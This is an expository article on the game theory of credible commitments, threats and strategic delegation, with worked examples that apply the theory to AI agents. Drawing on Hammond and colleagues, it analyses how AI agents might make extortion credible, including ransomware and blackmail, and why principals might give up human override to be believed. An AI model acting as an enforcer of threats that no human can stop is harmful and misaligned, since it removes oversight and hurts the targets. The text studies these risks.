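# Credible commitments and threats among AI agents, and the incentive to delegate

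## What makes a commitment or a threat credible

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a commitment is a step by which someone gives up the freedom to act differently later. People commit themselves by signing contracts, paying deposits, or announcing policies in public so that dropping them would be embarrassing. They usually do this to change what somebody else does. For example, a bank lends because the borrower has signed a contract that a court will enforce. Most of the theory comes from economics and from Cold War thinking about nuclear deterrence. AI agents are programs that act for a person, firm or state without asking for approval at every step. AI researchers have taken up the theory because these agents have begun to deal with one another, and because a program might be able to bind itself more tightly than a person can.

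Much of the theory goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) presents a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." If a negotiator can always concede a little more, the other side will wait for him to do so. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

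### The basic terms

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say that an actor makes a *commitment* when it binds itself to a course of action, so that going back on it would be impossible or carry a penalty. They call a commitment *credible* when other actors believe that the committed party will follow through. Because credibility depends on what others believe, an actor can be bound to a course of action without being credible. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed cannot stop, but he gains nothing from this if nobody else on the road knows about it. An actor can also bluff successfully and get the benefit of a commitment it never made.

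A *threat* is a conditional commitment to harm the other party if it does not comply. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) explained that the threatener says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If he would be happy to do it, Schelling preferred to call the statement a *warning*. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, because most people would call them, but telling him that one will shoot is a threat. A warning is easier to make credible because it only has to convey true information about what the speaker wants, while the maker of a threat has to convince the other party that he will act against his own preference. People use threats to prevent an action (*deterrence*) or to bring one about (*compellence*).

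A *promise* is a conditional commitment to benefit or spare the other party if it complies, and an agreement needs one whenever somebody would gain by cheating on it. Schelling pointed out that the law gives corporations the right to be sued. This right is useful because a firm that nobody can sue will have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract. He also described a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly keep quiet afterwards. Both want the prisoner's promise of silence to be binding, but they may not find a way to make it so.

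An ordinary commitment also differs from a threat in its timing. Someone who commits unconditionally has in effect moved first, and the other side must respond to a choice that is already fixed. A threat fixes a reaction in advance but leaves the first move to the target, which Schelling called a commitment to a strategy for second move. Enforcing a threat is more demanding because the mechanism has to detect what the target did before it can respond.

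### Why nobody believes a costly threat

A threat is hard to make credible because the decision to carry it out comes after it has failed, when there is nothing left to gain from it. In another example from Schelling, a man threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. If the companion leaves it open, the man has to choose between putting up with the draught and killing them both. The companion knows in advance that he will put up with the draught, so the threat gives the companion no reason to close the window.

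Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. One starts with the last decision in the game and works out what the player making it would prefer at that point. One then moves to the previous decision, assuming that whoever makes it can foresee the later choice, and so on back to the beginning.

Schelling gave an example with two players, Row and Column. Column moves first and chooses option I or option II. If Column picks I, Row can reply in a way that pays Row 1 and Column 2, or in a way that pays both of them 0. Row would much rather Column picked II, which would pay Column 1, so Row threatens to answer I with the reply that pays both 0. But once Column has chosen I, Row does better by taking 1 than by carrying out the threat. Column foresees this, ignores the threat, chooses I and gets 2. If Column believed that Row had no choice but to carry out the threat, Column would expect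 0 from I and 1 from II, and would pick II.

The standard solution concept of game theory, *Nash equilibrium*, does not rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. "Column picks II, and Row would have punished I" meets this definition. Column has no reason to switch to I if Row would punish it, and Row never has to carry out the punishment because Column picks II. To exclude such cases, theorists added a stricter requirement, *subgame perfection*, under which each player's plan must be in that player's interest at every point the game could reach, including points it will not reach if everyone follows the plan. Row's threat fails this requirement because punishing Column would not be in Row's interest if Column did pick I. Myerson (2009), in *Learning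 from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traced this development partly to Schelling. Game theory in the 1950s had mostly assumed away the problem of commitment, and Reinhard Selten, who helped build the later theory, credited Schelling with first showing how much depends on whether players can commit.

A target can disregard even a sincere threat if it expects the threatener to change its mind when the time comes to act. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, but that they have also made threats in earnest and then changed their minds.

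Making a threat bigger does not obviously help. Schelling argued that if a threat is large enough to succeed, the threatener loses nothing by making it horrible, because nobody has to carry it out. Size does harm only when it makes the target doubt the threat, as it would if a city announced long prison terms for overtime parking. A threat can also work when the target would lose less than the threatener. For example, a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat works if the old car's owner believes it.

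Backward induction relies on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the target believes the threatener is rational. Many threats work because the target is unsure of this. In Schelling's example, a man on the porch says he will stab himself unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The second assumption is that the game ends. Someone who expects to make many more threats has a reason to carry out this one, even if it hurts him, so that people will believe the next. But in a single encounter between parties who know each other to be rational, the threatener needs a way to change what he will want or be able to do when the time comes to carry out the threat.

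### The game of Chicken

The usual model for this is Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each must swerve or go straight. If both swerve, neither gains anything. If only one swerves, that driver is humiliated and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash. The payoffs below give driver A's result first and driver B's second. The numbers are arbitrary, but their ranking defines the game.

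| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, since either of them could get 1 instead of 0 by going straight. The game has two equilibria in which the drivers make definite choices: A goes straight and B swerves, or B goes straight and A swerves. In each, the driver who swerves gets −1 but would get −10 by going straight. The payoffs don't favour either equilibrium over the other, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

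A third equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each driver picks at random with fixed odds. Let *p* be the probability that B goes straight. If A swerves, A gets 0 or −1, which averages −*p*. If A goes straight, A gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, which averages 1 − 11*p*. A is willing to leave the choice to chance only if these are equal:

−*p* = 1 − 11*p*, so *p* = 0.1.

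The same calculation applies to B, so each driver goes straight one time in ten, and they crash with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, slightly worse than if both had agreed to swerve.

Now suppose that A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it. A can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table is gone and B must choose between −1 and −10. B swerves, and A gets 1. A gained by giving up the option that had given B a reason to hold out, without becoming stronger or changing any payoff in the table. Schelling compared this to the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which recognises that two parties may lose the power to prevent a collision at different moments. A party commits itself by leaving the last clear chance with the other side and making sure the other side knows it.

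The knowing is essential. Suppose that the wheel goes out of the window and B is looking the other way, so B still goes straight one time in ten. A then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, exactly what A could expect with the wheel still attached. Meanwhile the chance of a crash has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. An unseen commitment in this game buys nothing and makes disaster ten times as likely. (If both drivers throw out their wheels at once, they crash for certain.)

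Shouting "I won't swerve" is much less convincing, because B can expect A to shout it whatever A intends. Schelling distinguished talk, which may require no sacrifice, from moves, which are evidence because they require a sacrifice or rule out a choice. Drivers in this model can only go straight or swerve. They cannot raise the risk of a crash gradually, as governments do in a crisis, and this limitation matters later.

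### Removing an option and raising its price

Throwing away the wheel binds by making retreat impossible. The other way to bind oneself is to leave retreat available and make it expensive.

Schelling used a house sale to illustrate a commitment that is expensive to break. A buyer thinks the house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both facts, so he won't believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is his limit. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see that $16,000 is now the buyer's real limit.

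The forfeit has to be large enough to work. With a forfeit of $3,000, the buyer would still come out ahead at any price below $17,000, and a patient seller could get nearly that much. The same condition applies in Chicken. Suppose A keeps the steering wheel but posts a bond that A loses by swerving. If B goes straight, A's payoff is −10 for going straight and −1 minus the bond for swerving. With a bond of 5, A still does better by swerving (−6 against −10), so B can hope to make A swerve by going straight. A prefers to go straight whatever B does only if the bond is above 9.

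Another weakness of binding by cost is that someone can undo it. The seller in Schelling's example can find the third party, offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, in which case the third party collects nothing. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that rounding them all up would cost too much. A vault with a time lock avoids this problem, as does a truck with a sign saying that the driver has no control over the alarm, because nobody on the spot has the power to undo the commitment. But this also makes removing the option to back down more dangerous. Schelling noted that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment behind it, and a party that has destroyed its own means of retreat cannot do so.

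A *commitment device* is any mechanism that enforces a commitment, whether by removing options or by penalizing them. Good ones are scarce. Schelling remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, but rather a collection of methods, most of them ambiguous or only occasionally available. He therefore thought the practical question was mostly institutional, about who can commit, how, and whether the other side will understand.

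### The claim about AI agents

AI agents might change the answer to that institutional question. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an agent that commits itself to erasing any private information that another party reveals to it. A person cannot reliably forget on demand. They also suggest that an agent could itself be the commitment device and carry out instructions that depend on complicated conditions, which a discarded steering wheel plainly cannot do. They expect that people will have incentives to build such systems, because credible commitments help parties to cooperate. From there they arrive at a more worrying conclusion, which one can set out as a chain of four steps:

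1. AI agents can make credible commitments, perhaps including some that people and organisations cannot make.
2. The same ability lets them make credible threats, and so supports extortion, the use of a threat to obtain something that the target would otherwise keep.
3. Other parties will believe such a threat only so far as no human can step in and stop it.
4. Anyone who wants others to believe their threats, including threats meant only to deter, therefore has an incentive to delegate the decision to an AI agent and give up the power to override it.

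The last two steps come from one sentence by Hammond and colleagues, who write that such commitments "may only be credible to the extent that a human cannot intervene". They cite no model or experiment for this claim, but it fits the older theory well. Schelling held that any loophole visible to the target weakens a threat, and that a threatener should leave as little discretion as possible over carrying it out. Backward induction leads to the same conclusion. If the *principal*, the person or state for whom the agent acts, can still call the agent off, the principal moves last, and the target will consider what the principal would prefer at that point.

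The fourth step shows that a principal has a reason to delegate, but not that delegating is better overall. A principal who gives up the ability to override the agent in order to be believed cannot stop it from acting on a mistake, such as the false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system that Hammond and colleagues mention. Whether the extra credibility is worth that risk depends on how often the threat works and how often the agent makes a mistake.

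## Why the same ability supports both cooperation and extortion

The second step in Hammond and colleagues' argument was that an agent able to make credible commitments can use them for threats as well as agreements. A few small games show why the two uses are hard to separate.

### What two parties gain by binding themselves

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of two parties who would both gain by cooperating but cannot rely on each other to do it. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) sets it in a divorce, where each spouse chooses once whether to be cooperative or aggressive. The illustrative payoffs below give the husband's result first.

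| | Wife cooperates | Wife is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Husband cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Husband is aggressive** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the wife does, the husband gets 1 more by being aggressive. The same is true for her, so both are aggressive and get 1 each.

Each spouse can now hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is aggressive against everyone else. When the wife has hired a flexible lawyer, the husband gets 3 if he does the same, 1 if he hires a tough lawyer or is aggressive himself, and 0 if he cooperates without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is his best choice here, and it is never worse than the alternatives whatever the wife does. Both spouses therefore hire flexible lawyers and get 3 each, although neither has a reputation to protect.

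This works because the lawyers respond to what kind of lawyer the other side has hired, not to what that lawyer ends up doing. Kalai and colleagues show the problem with responding to actions by imagining two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. The advertisements can't both be true, because each shop's price would have to be lower than the other's.

States in a dispute usually have no equivalent of these lawyers. War harms both sides, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they don't agree on a settlement instead of fighting. Part of his answer is that they cannot bind themselves to keep the agreement. He imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather be left alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help,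 because whoever is killed cannot retaliate later.

Fearon's model makes this precise. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, war would cost each of them 0.1, and whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Attacking is then worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, so each state needs at least 0.55 to stay peaceful. Together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. In general, no agreement holds if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here it raises that chance by 0.3, from 0.35 to 0.65, while the combined costs are 0.2. Both states would still prefer an even split to war if something could hold them to it.

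Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars in this direct way. He wrote that European leaders did not reason like this even in July 1914, and he thought it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle. He considered preventive war more common. In a preventive war, a declining state attacks while it still can because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that German fear of a rising Russia contributed to the First World War in this way, and that a credible Russian commitment not to expand its influence might have prevented the war.

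### Turning a commitment into extortion

Now suppose one party demands 30 from another and threatens to do 100 of harm if the other refuses. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 20 worse off.

| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **Target pays** | +30 | −30 |
| **Target refuses, threatener does the harm** | −20 | −100 |
| **Target refuses, threatener backs down** | 0 | 0 |

If the threatener cannot commit, the target refuses, because it can see that the threatener would rather back down than lose 20. If the threatener can commit, the target chooses between losing 30 and losing 100, and pays. It would pay any demand below 100. The cost of 20 no longer limits the demand, because the threatener never has to pay it when the threat works. (A human who might call the threat off lowers the harm that the target expects, and with it the most that the target will pay.)

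If the threatener demands 30, it gains 30 from each target that pays and loses 20 on each that refuses, so it makes a net gain as long as fewer than three in five targets refuse.

In the divorce, commitment raised the couple's combined payoff from 2 to 6. In the extortion example, it only moved 30 from one party to the other. Commitment works the same way in both cases, because one party fixes in advance how it will respond and the other adjusts.

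The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers both cooperation and extortion. In any two-person game, suitable commitment devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as the other player could hold them down to. In the divorce this minimum is 1. Suppose the husband's lawyer will settle only on these terms: with probability 0.6 the husband is aggressive while the wife cooperates, and with probability 0.4 both cooperate. He averages 3.6 and she averages 1.2. If her lawyer rejects the terms, his lawyer is aggressive and she gets at most 1, so she does better by accepting. If her lawyer is likewise aggressive unless the husband's lawyer keeps to these terms, the husband's lawyer has no reason to change them. This is an equilibrium, as the even split was, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. Kalai and colleagues described their devices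 as mathematical constructions and left open which of them could exist in practice.

A similar result holds for agents that can simulate each other before acting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises 2023 work by Kovarik and colleagues, who found that costly simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make the parties worse off by enabling new threats.

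### Why an extortionist also needs to make promises

An extortionist has to make a credible promise to spare a target that pays, as well as a credible threat. The target in the extortion example pays because it expects payment to prevent the harm. If the threatener might take the money and do the harm anyway, paying becomes less attractive. A target that pays 30 and still suffers the harm loses 130. If it is sure that refusing will bring the harm, it does better to pay only if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below 70%. It may also worry that the threatener will come back with another demand.

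Ransomware is a case in which the promise matters most. It is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be opened without a key, which the attacker offers to sell. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. The victim has no reason to doubt the threat, because the attacker has already locked the files and can leave them locked at no loss to himself. But once the attacker has the money, he gains nothing by sending the key, and the victim can foresee this.

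Suppose a ransomware attacker has encrypted files worth 100 to the victim. A victim who sees an even chance of getting the files back will pay at most 50. If the attacker could commit to restoring them, he could charge almost 100. He might make that commitment with a program that holds the payment and releases it only after the key has opened the files. Honest people selling digital goods to strangers would want the same program.

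Hammond and colleagues give the example of a helpful commitment in which an agent binds itself to erase private information, but the same ability could also support blackmail. A blackmailer with embarrassing photographs has trouble proving that he has kept no copies, which gives his victim a reason not to pay. An agent that could prove it had kept none would remove that reason.

### What committing first is worth

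Game theorists have studied how much a player gains in general by committing before the other player moves. The player who commits is the *leader*. The other player, the *follower*, sees the commitment and makes the best reply to it. The leader can commit to a definite action or to a random choice with fixed odds.

| | B picks left | B picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A picks down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

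If the players choose simultaneously, A plays up because it is better for A whatever B does. B therefore plays left, and each gets 1. If A can first commit to down, B plays right, and A gets 2 while B still gets 1. But A can do even better by committing to a random choice that is very slightly more likely to be down than up. B still prefers right, and A now averages almost 2.5. B averages about 0.5, half of what B would get if A could not commit.

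von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games of this kind the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those the same player would get from any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They are also at least as high as the payoffs from any *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players follow advice based on a random signal and neither gains by ignoring it. An earlier version, von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, adds that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number except in special cases. The result covers threats too, if the leader's available strategies include rules such as "do the harm if the target refuses". But it is a result about the leader's payoff only, and the follower may lose, as B did.

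*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) calculates the largest possible gain from committing first in various classes of games, and the average gain in randomly drawn games. It also measures how much more a leader can gain by committing to set probabilities over several actions instead of to a single action.

Hammond and colleagues cite both lines of work when they write that the ability to commit, "if used carefully", generally "strictly empowers" the agent that has it. That is somewhat stronger than the theorem, which says only that a leader does at least as well. The theorem also has conditions that may not hold for AI agents:

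- There are two players. With three or more, von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail.
- The leader can choose any strategy to commit to. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that a leader who has only certain commitments available can end up with less than the worst payoff from moving simultaneously.
- The follower sees the commitment for free. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing the leader's action makes the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games the same as if nobody could observe it. A follower who can predict the leader's action won't pay to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to stick to it. The advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational.

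A leader can also choose a bad commitment. Hammond and colleagues note that others can exploit an agent that has committed to cooperating unconditionally. Their example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose unlimited-shrimp offer some have blamed for its bankruptcy.

### How threats affect a deal when nobody carries them out

In the extortion example, the threatener makes one final demand, which the target can only accept or refuse. Often both sides bargain instead, and a threat then affects the outcome by changing what each would lose if the talks failed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to cover this. In the model, each player first declares what he will do if they fail to agree. The players then agree on the best joint outcome, so neither carries out his threat, but both threats influence how they divide the gain from avoiding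 the threatened outcome.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give a simple formula for cases in which the players can pay each other. Let *s* be the largest total payoff that the players can reach together. Let *d* be the value of a contest in which the first player tries to make the difference between his own payoff and the other's as large as possible, while the other tries to make it small. The players then receive

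(*s* + *d*)/2 and (*s* − *d*)/2.

In the extortion example, *s* is 0 because a payment only moves money from the target to the threatener. If the threatener does the harm, it gets −20 and the target gets −100, so *d* is the difference, 80. The threatener therefore receives 40 and the target loses 40. The same result follows from splitting the 120 that an agreement saves them in total. Each gains 60, which takes the threatener from −20 to 40 and the target from −100 to −40.

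The payment is half the difference between the harm the threat would do to the target and the harm that carrying it out would do to the threatener, so it is zero when the two are equal. Unlike in the take-it-or-leave-it version, the threatener's potential loss lowers the payment even though the threat is never carried out, because it makes failing to agree worse for the threatener too.

Kohlberg and Neyman use the many-player version of the formula to study officials who can block other people's business. If a large number of people can produce something only with one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth about 25% of their total output in possible side payments. If they need approval from two regulators, the two positions together are worth 42%. If approval from either one is enough, the combined value falls to 8.5%. Penalties for blocking production without a valid reason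 also reduce the value of a regulator's position. If the expected penalty is a fraction *c* of the lost output, the value is multiplied by (1 − *c*)², so a penalty equal to half the lost output would cut 25% to about 6%.

Nash's model assumes that players will carry out the threats they declare, which is what commitment has to ensure. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining as alternating offers, with and without commitment, and got results that differed from the standard ones unless they added further assumptions. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when players interact repeatedly. The payment of 40 is therefore best read as the value of a threat to a player who can already make it credible.

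The formula also shows why people might spend a lot on threats and gain nothing. Suppose that the target acquires the same ability to do 100 of harm at a cost of 20. The two threats cancel, *d* falls to 0 and neither side pays the other, but both have paid for the means of threatening. Neither can safely give it up while the other keeps it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) describes an "arms race" in commitments among AI assistants, programs that act on behalf of individual users. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) predicts that agents will compete to commit first and so become the "Stackelberg player", a term named after the economist who introduced the leader-follower model. An agent might, for example, flood the network with traffic so that a mediator never receives the other agents' commitments.

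### Could a device allow promises and exclude threats?

Hammond and colleagues doubt that anyone can entirely separate beneficial uses of commitment from harmful ones, for example by building devices that enforce promises but not threats. One reason is that harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so a device would need a baseline for comparison.

Suppose one government gives a poorer country 100 a year and commits to stopping unless that country changes a policy. Another government has never given the country anything, and commits to giving it 100 a year if it changes the same policy. In both cases the country gets 100 a year if it complies and nothing if it doesn't. Most people would call the first commitment a threat and the second a promise, though the only difference is whether the government was already giving the money.

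At least three baselines are possible: how the target was doing before, what the other party would have done if it could not make demands, and what the target has a right to. They give different answers in ordinary cases.

| | Worse than before? | Worse than if no demand were possible? | Worse than the target has a right to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strike for higher pay** | Yes | Yes, if the workers would have stayed at the old wage | No, where the law protects strikes |
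| **Consumer boycott** | Yes | Yes, if the customers would have kept buying | No |
| **Lawsuit unless the other side settles** | Yes | Only if the plaintiff would not have sued anyway | Only if the claim is bad |
| **Withdrawal of aid** | Yes | Only if the donor would have kept giving | Usually not, unless the donor had promised it |

The first baseline is the easiest for a program to check, but it would rule out strikes and boycotts, which many people want to permit. It is also easy to manipulate. A ransomware attacker locks the files first and then offers to unlock them for money. If the baseline is the situation at the moment of the offer, he is promising a benefit, and a device that holds the payment until the key works would process the deal as an ordinary sale. The baseline would have to be the situation before the attack, and the device would need information about who carried it out.

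The second baseline fits Schelling's distinction between a threat and a warning, since a plaintiff who would sue anyway is only giving a warning. But it depends on what somebody would have done in a situation that never arose, and that person has a strong incentive to lie about it. The third is probably closest to what people mean by extortion, but it requires a judgement about rights. Courts make such judgements when they refuse to enforce a contract signed under duress. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that smart contracts, programs that enforce agreements automatically, could let parties commit themselves without a central authority. This is useful where no court is available, but it also means that no court can refuse to enforce an extortionist's contract.

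Even a device that could recognise and exclude every threat would also exclude some cooperation. In the game of Chicken, both drivers would like an agreement to swerve, which is worth 0 to each, but either could then gain 1 by going straight. Suppose each driver can install a device that swerves for a car with the same device and goes straight against any other. If one driver installs it, the other gets −1 at best without it, so both install it and both swerve. The agreement holds only because the device would crash into a driver who insisted on going straight. This is a threat in the full sense, since the crash would leave the device's owner with −10 instead of the −1 from swerving. If the device swerved for everybody, the other driver would take advantage of it by going straight.

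Threats can also protect people who have no part in the bargain. Suppose that a factory can save 30 by dumping waste that does 200 of damage to a town. The town could punish the factory afterwards, which would cost the factory 100 and the town 20. If the town cannot commit to doing so, the factory may expect it to save its 20 once the damage is done. If the town can commit, the factory does not dump, no punishment is carried out, and the two together are better off by 170. As in the extortion example, the target gives up 30 to avoid 100 of harm that would cost the threatener 20 to inflict. A device that used only these three numbers could not distinguish the town from the extortionist.

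Agreements made in advance can sometimes replace such threats. In evolutionary models, where strategies that do well spread through a population, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that players who arrange commitments beforehand reach more cooperation than players who punish others at their own expense. This holds when the benefits of cooperation justify the cost of arranging the commitment, and commitments work especially well when players insist on sharing that cost. But both sides need a reason to agree, and a factory that profits from dumping has none unless the town pays or threatens it.

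## Delegating to an agent as a way of committing

People delegated decisions to other people to seem more committed long before they could delegate them to machines. Schelling saw two advantages in sending an agent to bargain. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or pick an agent who has his own reasons to be stubborn. In Schelling's example, a car insurance company's threat to sue is more convincing than a motorist's, because the company will deal with many more accidents and wants people to believe its future threats.

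In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described how delegating to an agent can make a threat credible. Extortionists employ thugs and sadists, and governments openly give authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. The principal might shrink from carrying out a threat that had failed, but the agent would not. Schelling added that a rational player may therefore do well to choose an irrational agent.

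Suppose the threatener in the earlier extortion example, who would lose 20 by doing the harm, lets an enforcer decide whether to do it. The enforcer would lose nothing by doing the harm and has a grudge against the target. The threatener would still rather not lose the 20, but he no longer makes the choice, so the target pays.

### Why an owner might reward a manager for sales

Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers modelled it for competing companies in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) examined how owners would design their managers' pay. Its model has two firms, each with an owner who wants profit and a manager who decides how much to produce. The owners choose the pay contracts first. The managers then see each other's contracts and choose their output at the same time.

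Suppose the market price is 80 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 20 to make. A manager who maximises profit produces 30 minus half of what he expects his rival to produce. Two such managers produce 20 each, the price is 40, and each firm earns 400.

Now owner A puts a weight of 40% on profit and 60% on sales revenue in his manager's pay. Costs enter only through the profit part, so the manager behaves as if each unit cost 8 instead of 20. He produces 36 minus half of what he expects his rival to produce. B's manager sees the contract, expects A's output to rise and cuts his own to 16, while A's manager produces 28. The price falls to 36, but A earns 448 and B only 256. A gains even though his manager no longer tries to maximise A's profit.

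Owner B can do the same, and the four possible outcomes are as follows, with A's profit first.

| | B rewards profit only | B also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A rewards profit only** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **A also rewards sales** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

Each owner does better by rewarding sales, whatever the other does. If both do it, the managers make 24 units each, the price drops to 32, and each owner earns 288 instead of 400. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their customers benefit from the lower price.

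Fershtman and Judd found the opposite when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. Suppose the number of units each firm sells is 86 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and each unit again costs 20. Managers who maximise profit charge 42, and each firm earns 968. Each owner now wants a less aggressive manager, because a firm that visibly intends to charge more encourages its rival to charge more too. In equilibrium, the owners write contracts that make their managers behave as if a unit cost 23. Prices rise to 44 and each firm earns 1,008, so both owners gain at their customers' expense.

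Owners therefore distort their managers' incentives in whichever direction gets a useful reaction from the other side. An aggressive agent is useful when the other side responds to aggression by giving way, as in Chicken. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) reports an experiment in which owners chose between a profit contract and one with a sales bonus. Contrary to the theory, they rarely chose the bonus. Their choice made sense because managers with different contracts did not produce the amounts the theory predicts. In the example here, if B's manager kept producing 20 while A's made 28, A would earn only 336 and would regret the bonus.

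### Whether the other side can see the instructions

B's manager cuts output only because he knows that A's manager gets a sales bonus. If A keeps the bonus secret and B's manager expects an ordinary contract, B's manager produces 20. The bonus still leads A's manager to produce more, 26, so A earns 364 instead of the 400 it would earn with an ordinary contract.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether contracts that outsiders can't observe ever work as commitments. He concluded that they don't if everybody knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems between them, such as getting the agent to work hard. But he thought these conditions typically fail, in which case a contract that the principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk with him may also commit him. For instance,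 if everyone knows that salespeople in an industry need commissions to work hard, a rival who hasn't seen their contracts can still expect them to prioritize sales volume.

Some evidence from real companies suggests that disclosure matters. Bloomfield found that firms adjusted their production in response to rivals' disclosed use of revenue-based pay for chief executives. He found no similar pattern for contracts that rivals had not disclosed, though he called the evidence descriptive.

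The other side may also misread the instructions, and Kyle Bagwell pointed out in 1995 that even slight errors of observation can undo a commitment. Suppose B's manager misreads A's contract one time in a hundred, and everybody is certain that A has chosen the sales bonus. If B's manager reads that A has an ordinary profit contract, he will conclude that he has misread it and produce 16 anyway. But then A does better with an ordinary contract, because its manager would produce 22 and A would earn 484 instead of 448. So nobody can be certain that A has chosen the sales bonus.

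Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the advantage can survive if the leader is slightly unpredictable. In the small leadership game in the last section, A got 1 without commitment and 2 by committing to down. If B misreads A's move one time in a hundred, there is an equilibrium in which A plays down 99% of the time. When B reads "up", A is then equally likely to have played up or down, so B has a reason to take the reading seriously. B responds with left about half the time, which is enough to discourage A from playing up more often. A averages about 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. The equilibrium in which A gains nothing also exists, so small errors make the value of a commitment uncertain but don't necessarily destroy it.

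### Whether the principal can secretly change them

Showing the other side a contract doesn't commit the principal if he can secretly replace it afterwards. Suppose B's manager has seen the sales bonus and is about to produce 16 units. Owner A can now offer his own manager an ordinary profit contract, with a little extra pay to make him agree. The manager then produces 22, and A earns 484 before paying him. B's manager can foresee this switch. If he does, he won't cut his output to 16, and the outcome moves back toward 20 units each.

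Fershtman and Judd avoided this problem by assuming that firms rarely change their managers' contracts. This is plausible for executive pay, but less so for a one-time threat. Once the target refuses to pay, the extortionist can save 20 by persuading his enforcer to stop. If the enforcer works for a bonus of 5, an offer of 6 will change his mind and leave the extortionist better off. An enforcer who hates the target is harder to buy off, which is a reason to choose an agent for his character and not rely only on a contract.

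### What delegates do in bargaining experiments

Sending a delegate can change how people respond to an offer even when it adds no commitment. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, ran an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The proposer's offer is already final, so using a delegate cannot commit him further. Proposers still got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether using one was required or optional. One possible reason is that responders feel less inclined to punish a proposer for an offer that somebody else made.

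A responder has more to gain from commitment. If the proposer knew that the responder's delegate had orders to refuse anything below half, he would have to offer half. Fershtman and Gneezy tested the case in which the proposer could not observe the delegation. They found that delegating reduced the responder's share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. A person who sends an AI agent to negotiate could run into the same problem. If the other side assumes that such agents are accommodating, hidden instructions to be stubborn won't help, and the agent may attract worse offers than the person would have.

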